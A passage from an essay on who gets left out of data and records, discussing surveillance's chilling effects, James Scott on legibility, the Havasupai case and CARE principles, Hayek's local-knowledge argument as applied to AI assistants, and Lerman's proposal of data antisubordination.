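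Recording everyone's purchases would still miss unpaid care and people's reasons for what they do. To capture those, a government would have to record people's homes, movements and conversations, which would be more intrusive than recording what they buy.

People also behave differently when they think someone is watching. Penney (2016) showed that readership of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the American government was monitoring, even though reading them was legal. Keeping receipts probably doesn't change which vegetables people buy, and a defender of recording might argue that people get used to being watched. But they are less likely to ignore it when it comes to religion, sex or politics, where they have more to fear and their values may matter more to them.

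### Good reasons to stay unrecorded

The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments simplify societies to control them. They standardised measures, mapped landholdings and gave people fixed surnames so that officials could tax and conscript strangers. Scott called this making a population legible. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), he argued that many people in the hills of Southeast Asia had moved there to escape such states, and grew scattered root crops partly because tax collectors could not easily find or seize them. Historians dispute how deliberate this was.

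Scott accepts that legibility has benefits, since officials need to know where children live to vaccinate them. But a register can outlast the government that made it. He reproduces a map from 1941 on which Amsterdam's statistics office marked where the city's Jews lived, with one dot for every ten people. The occupying Germans used such information to deport them. Laws limiting how officials use records can reduce this danger, but a later government can repeal them.

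None of this shows that unrecorded people generally want to stay that way, since many of them simply can't afford a phone.

### Data about a community

Individual consent may not be enough when data describe a group. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers, largely because they hoped to learn about diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. The university settled with the tribe in 2010.

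The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 in response to cases like this. Under these principles, an Indigenous people should have a say in who collects data about it and for what purpose, even if individual members would agree to take part.

A community's leaders may not speak for all its members. A council of older men could refuse a survey that would have shown what young women want. But outsiders who bypass the council also decide for the community which questions matter. Some communities have taken part in data collection without giving up control of the data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days and used it to build speech recognition software, but refused to give the recordings to large technology companies.

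### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek had an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed to be recorded. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that many decisions depend on "the particular circumstances of time and place", which are scattered among millions of people and keep changing. Statisticians cannot pass this knowledge to a central planner, because compiling statistics means ignoring small differences. Hayek thought people on the spot should make the decisions, guided by prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and people worldwide use less of it without needing to know why.

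Hayek had asked where the numbers in a planned economy's equations would come from. Oskar Lange replied in 1967 that a computer could now solve the equations in under a second, but this does not answer Hayek's question.

AI systems that can talk with people are a better answer. The villager may know that the road floods after rain, that the nurse is away on Tuesdays and that a neighbour might lend her a motorcycle. She could tell an assistant these things, which nobody would put on a questionnaire, and correct them the next week. Hayek's argument is weaker where the only difficulty was passing on what people already know and are willing to say.

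But people don't always know what they want before they face a real choice. GiveWell admits that its own staff, who often work with small probabilities, are confused about what they would pay for a 5 in 1,000 reduction in their risk of death. A long conversation might help the villager form a view, but the assistant might also talk her into one.

People can also exaggerate freely when asked what they want, because they don't have to give anything up as a buyer does. If two villages want a bridge and there is money for only one, both have reason to call theirs vital.

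How much of what the villager says gets used depends on who acts on it. A ministry that reduces a million conversations to "wants a clinic" again loses the details about the flood and the motorcycle. An assistant could use those details immediately, for instance by booking her a visit on a dry Wednesday, but then the decision is local, as Hayek recommended. AI may therefore help local decision-making at least as much as it helps central planning.

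His own solution also leaves people out. A family with $2 that spends half of it on clean water adds $1 to demand, while a family with $1,000 that spends 1% of it on a garden fountain adds $10. Prices reflect what people can pay, so they are a bad record of what the poorest people want.

### Lerman's middle position

Lerman (2013), in *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, compares two imaginary Americans. One lives in Manhattan, and her phone, bank cards and streaming accounts record much of her day. The other lives in Camden, a poor city in New Jersey. He works part-time for cash, has no phone, and uses the internet only at the library. Lerman fears that businesses and governments relying on data will cater to her and overlook him.

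He does not conclude that anybody should record the man in Camden. He thinks it would be strange to collect everyone's information in the name of equality. Collecting it in proportion to race and class would intrude on people's privacy twice, because it would mean first finding out each person's race and class.

Lerman instead proposes a legal principle he calls data antisubordination. Under it, the state should not treat people worse when allocating public goods because they leave few records. Public bodies might have to consider how their use of data affects people missing from it, and perhaps reduce the harm. Courts could check whether those people had a voice in the process, but would not dictate the result. Lerman would extend the principle in some form to large companies. He thinks a new law is necessary because American equal protection law does not treat the poor as a protected class.

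Under the proposal, people would be entitled to consideration whether or not they are recorded, so someone could stay out of the data without losing a share of public services. Its weakness is that an official could easily meet the duty to consider people formally, by writing that some citizens are offline, and then close the offices anyway.

A court would need something more definite to check, such as whether the government had counted the people missing from its records, interviewed a random sample of them, and kept a way to claim benefits without a device. Interviewing 200 unrecorded people out of 24 million would not reduce the privacy of the rest. South Africa's High Court could rule against online-only applications without new doctrine because the constitution already included a right to social assistance.

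A community that doesn't want outsiders to study it might refuse even 200 interviews. Officials should respect that refusal, but they would still have to decide about the community's water and clinic. They could follow Nussbaum and offer both.
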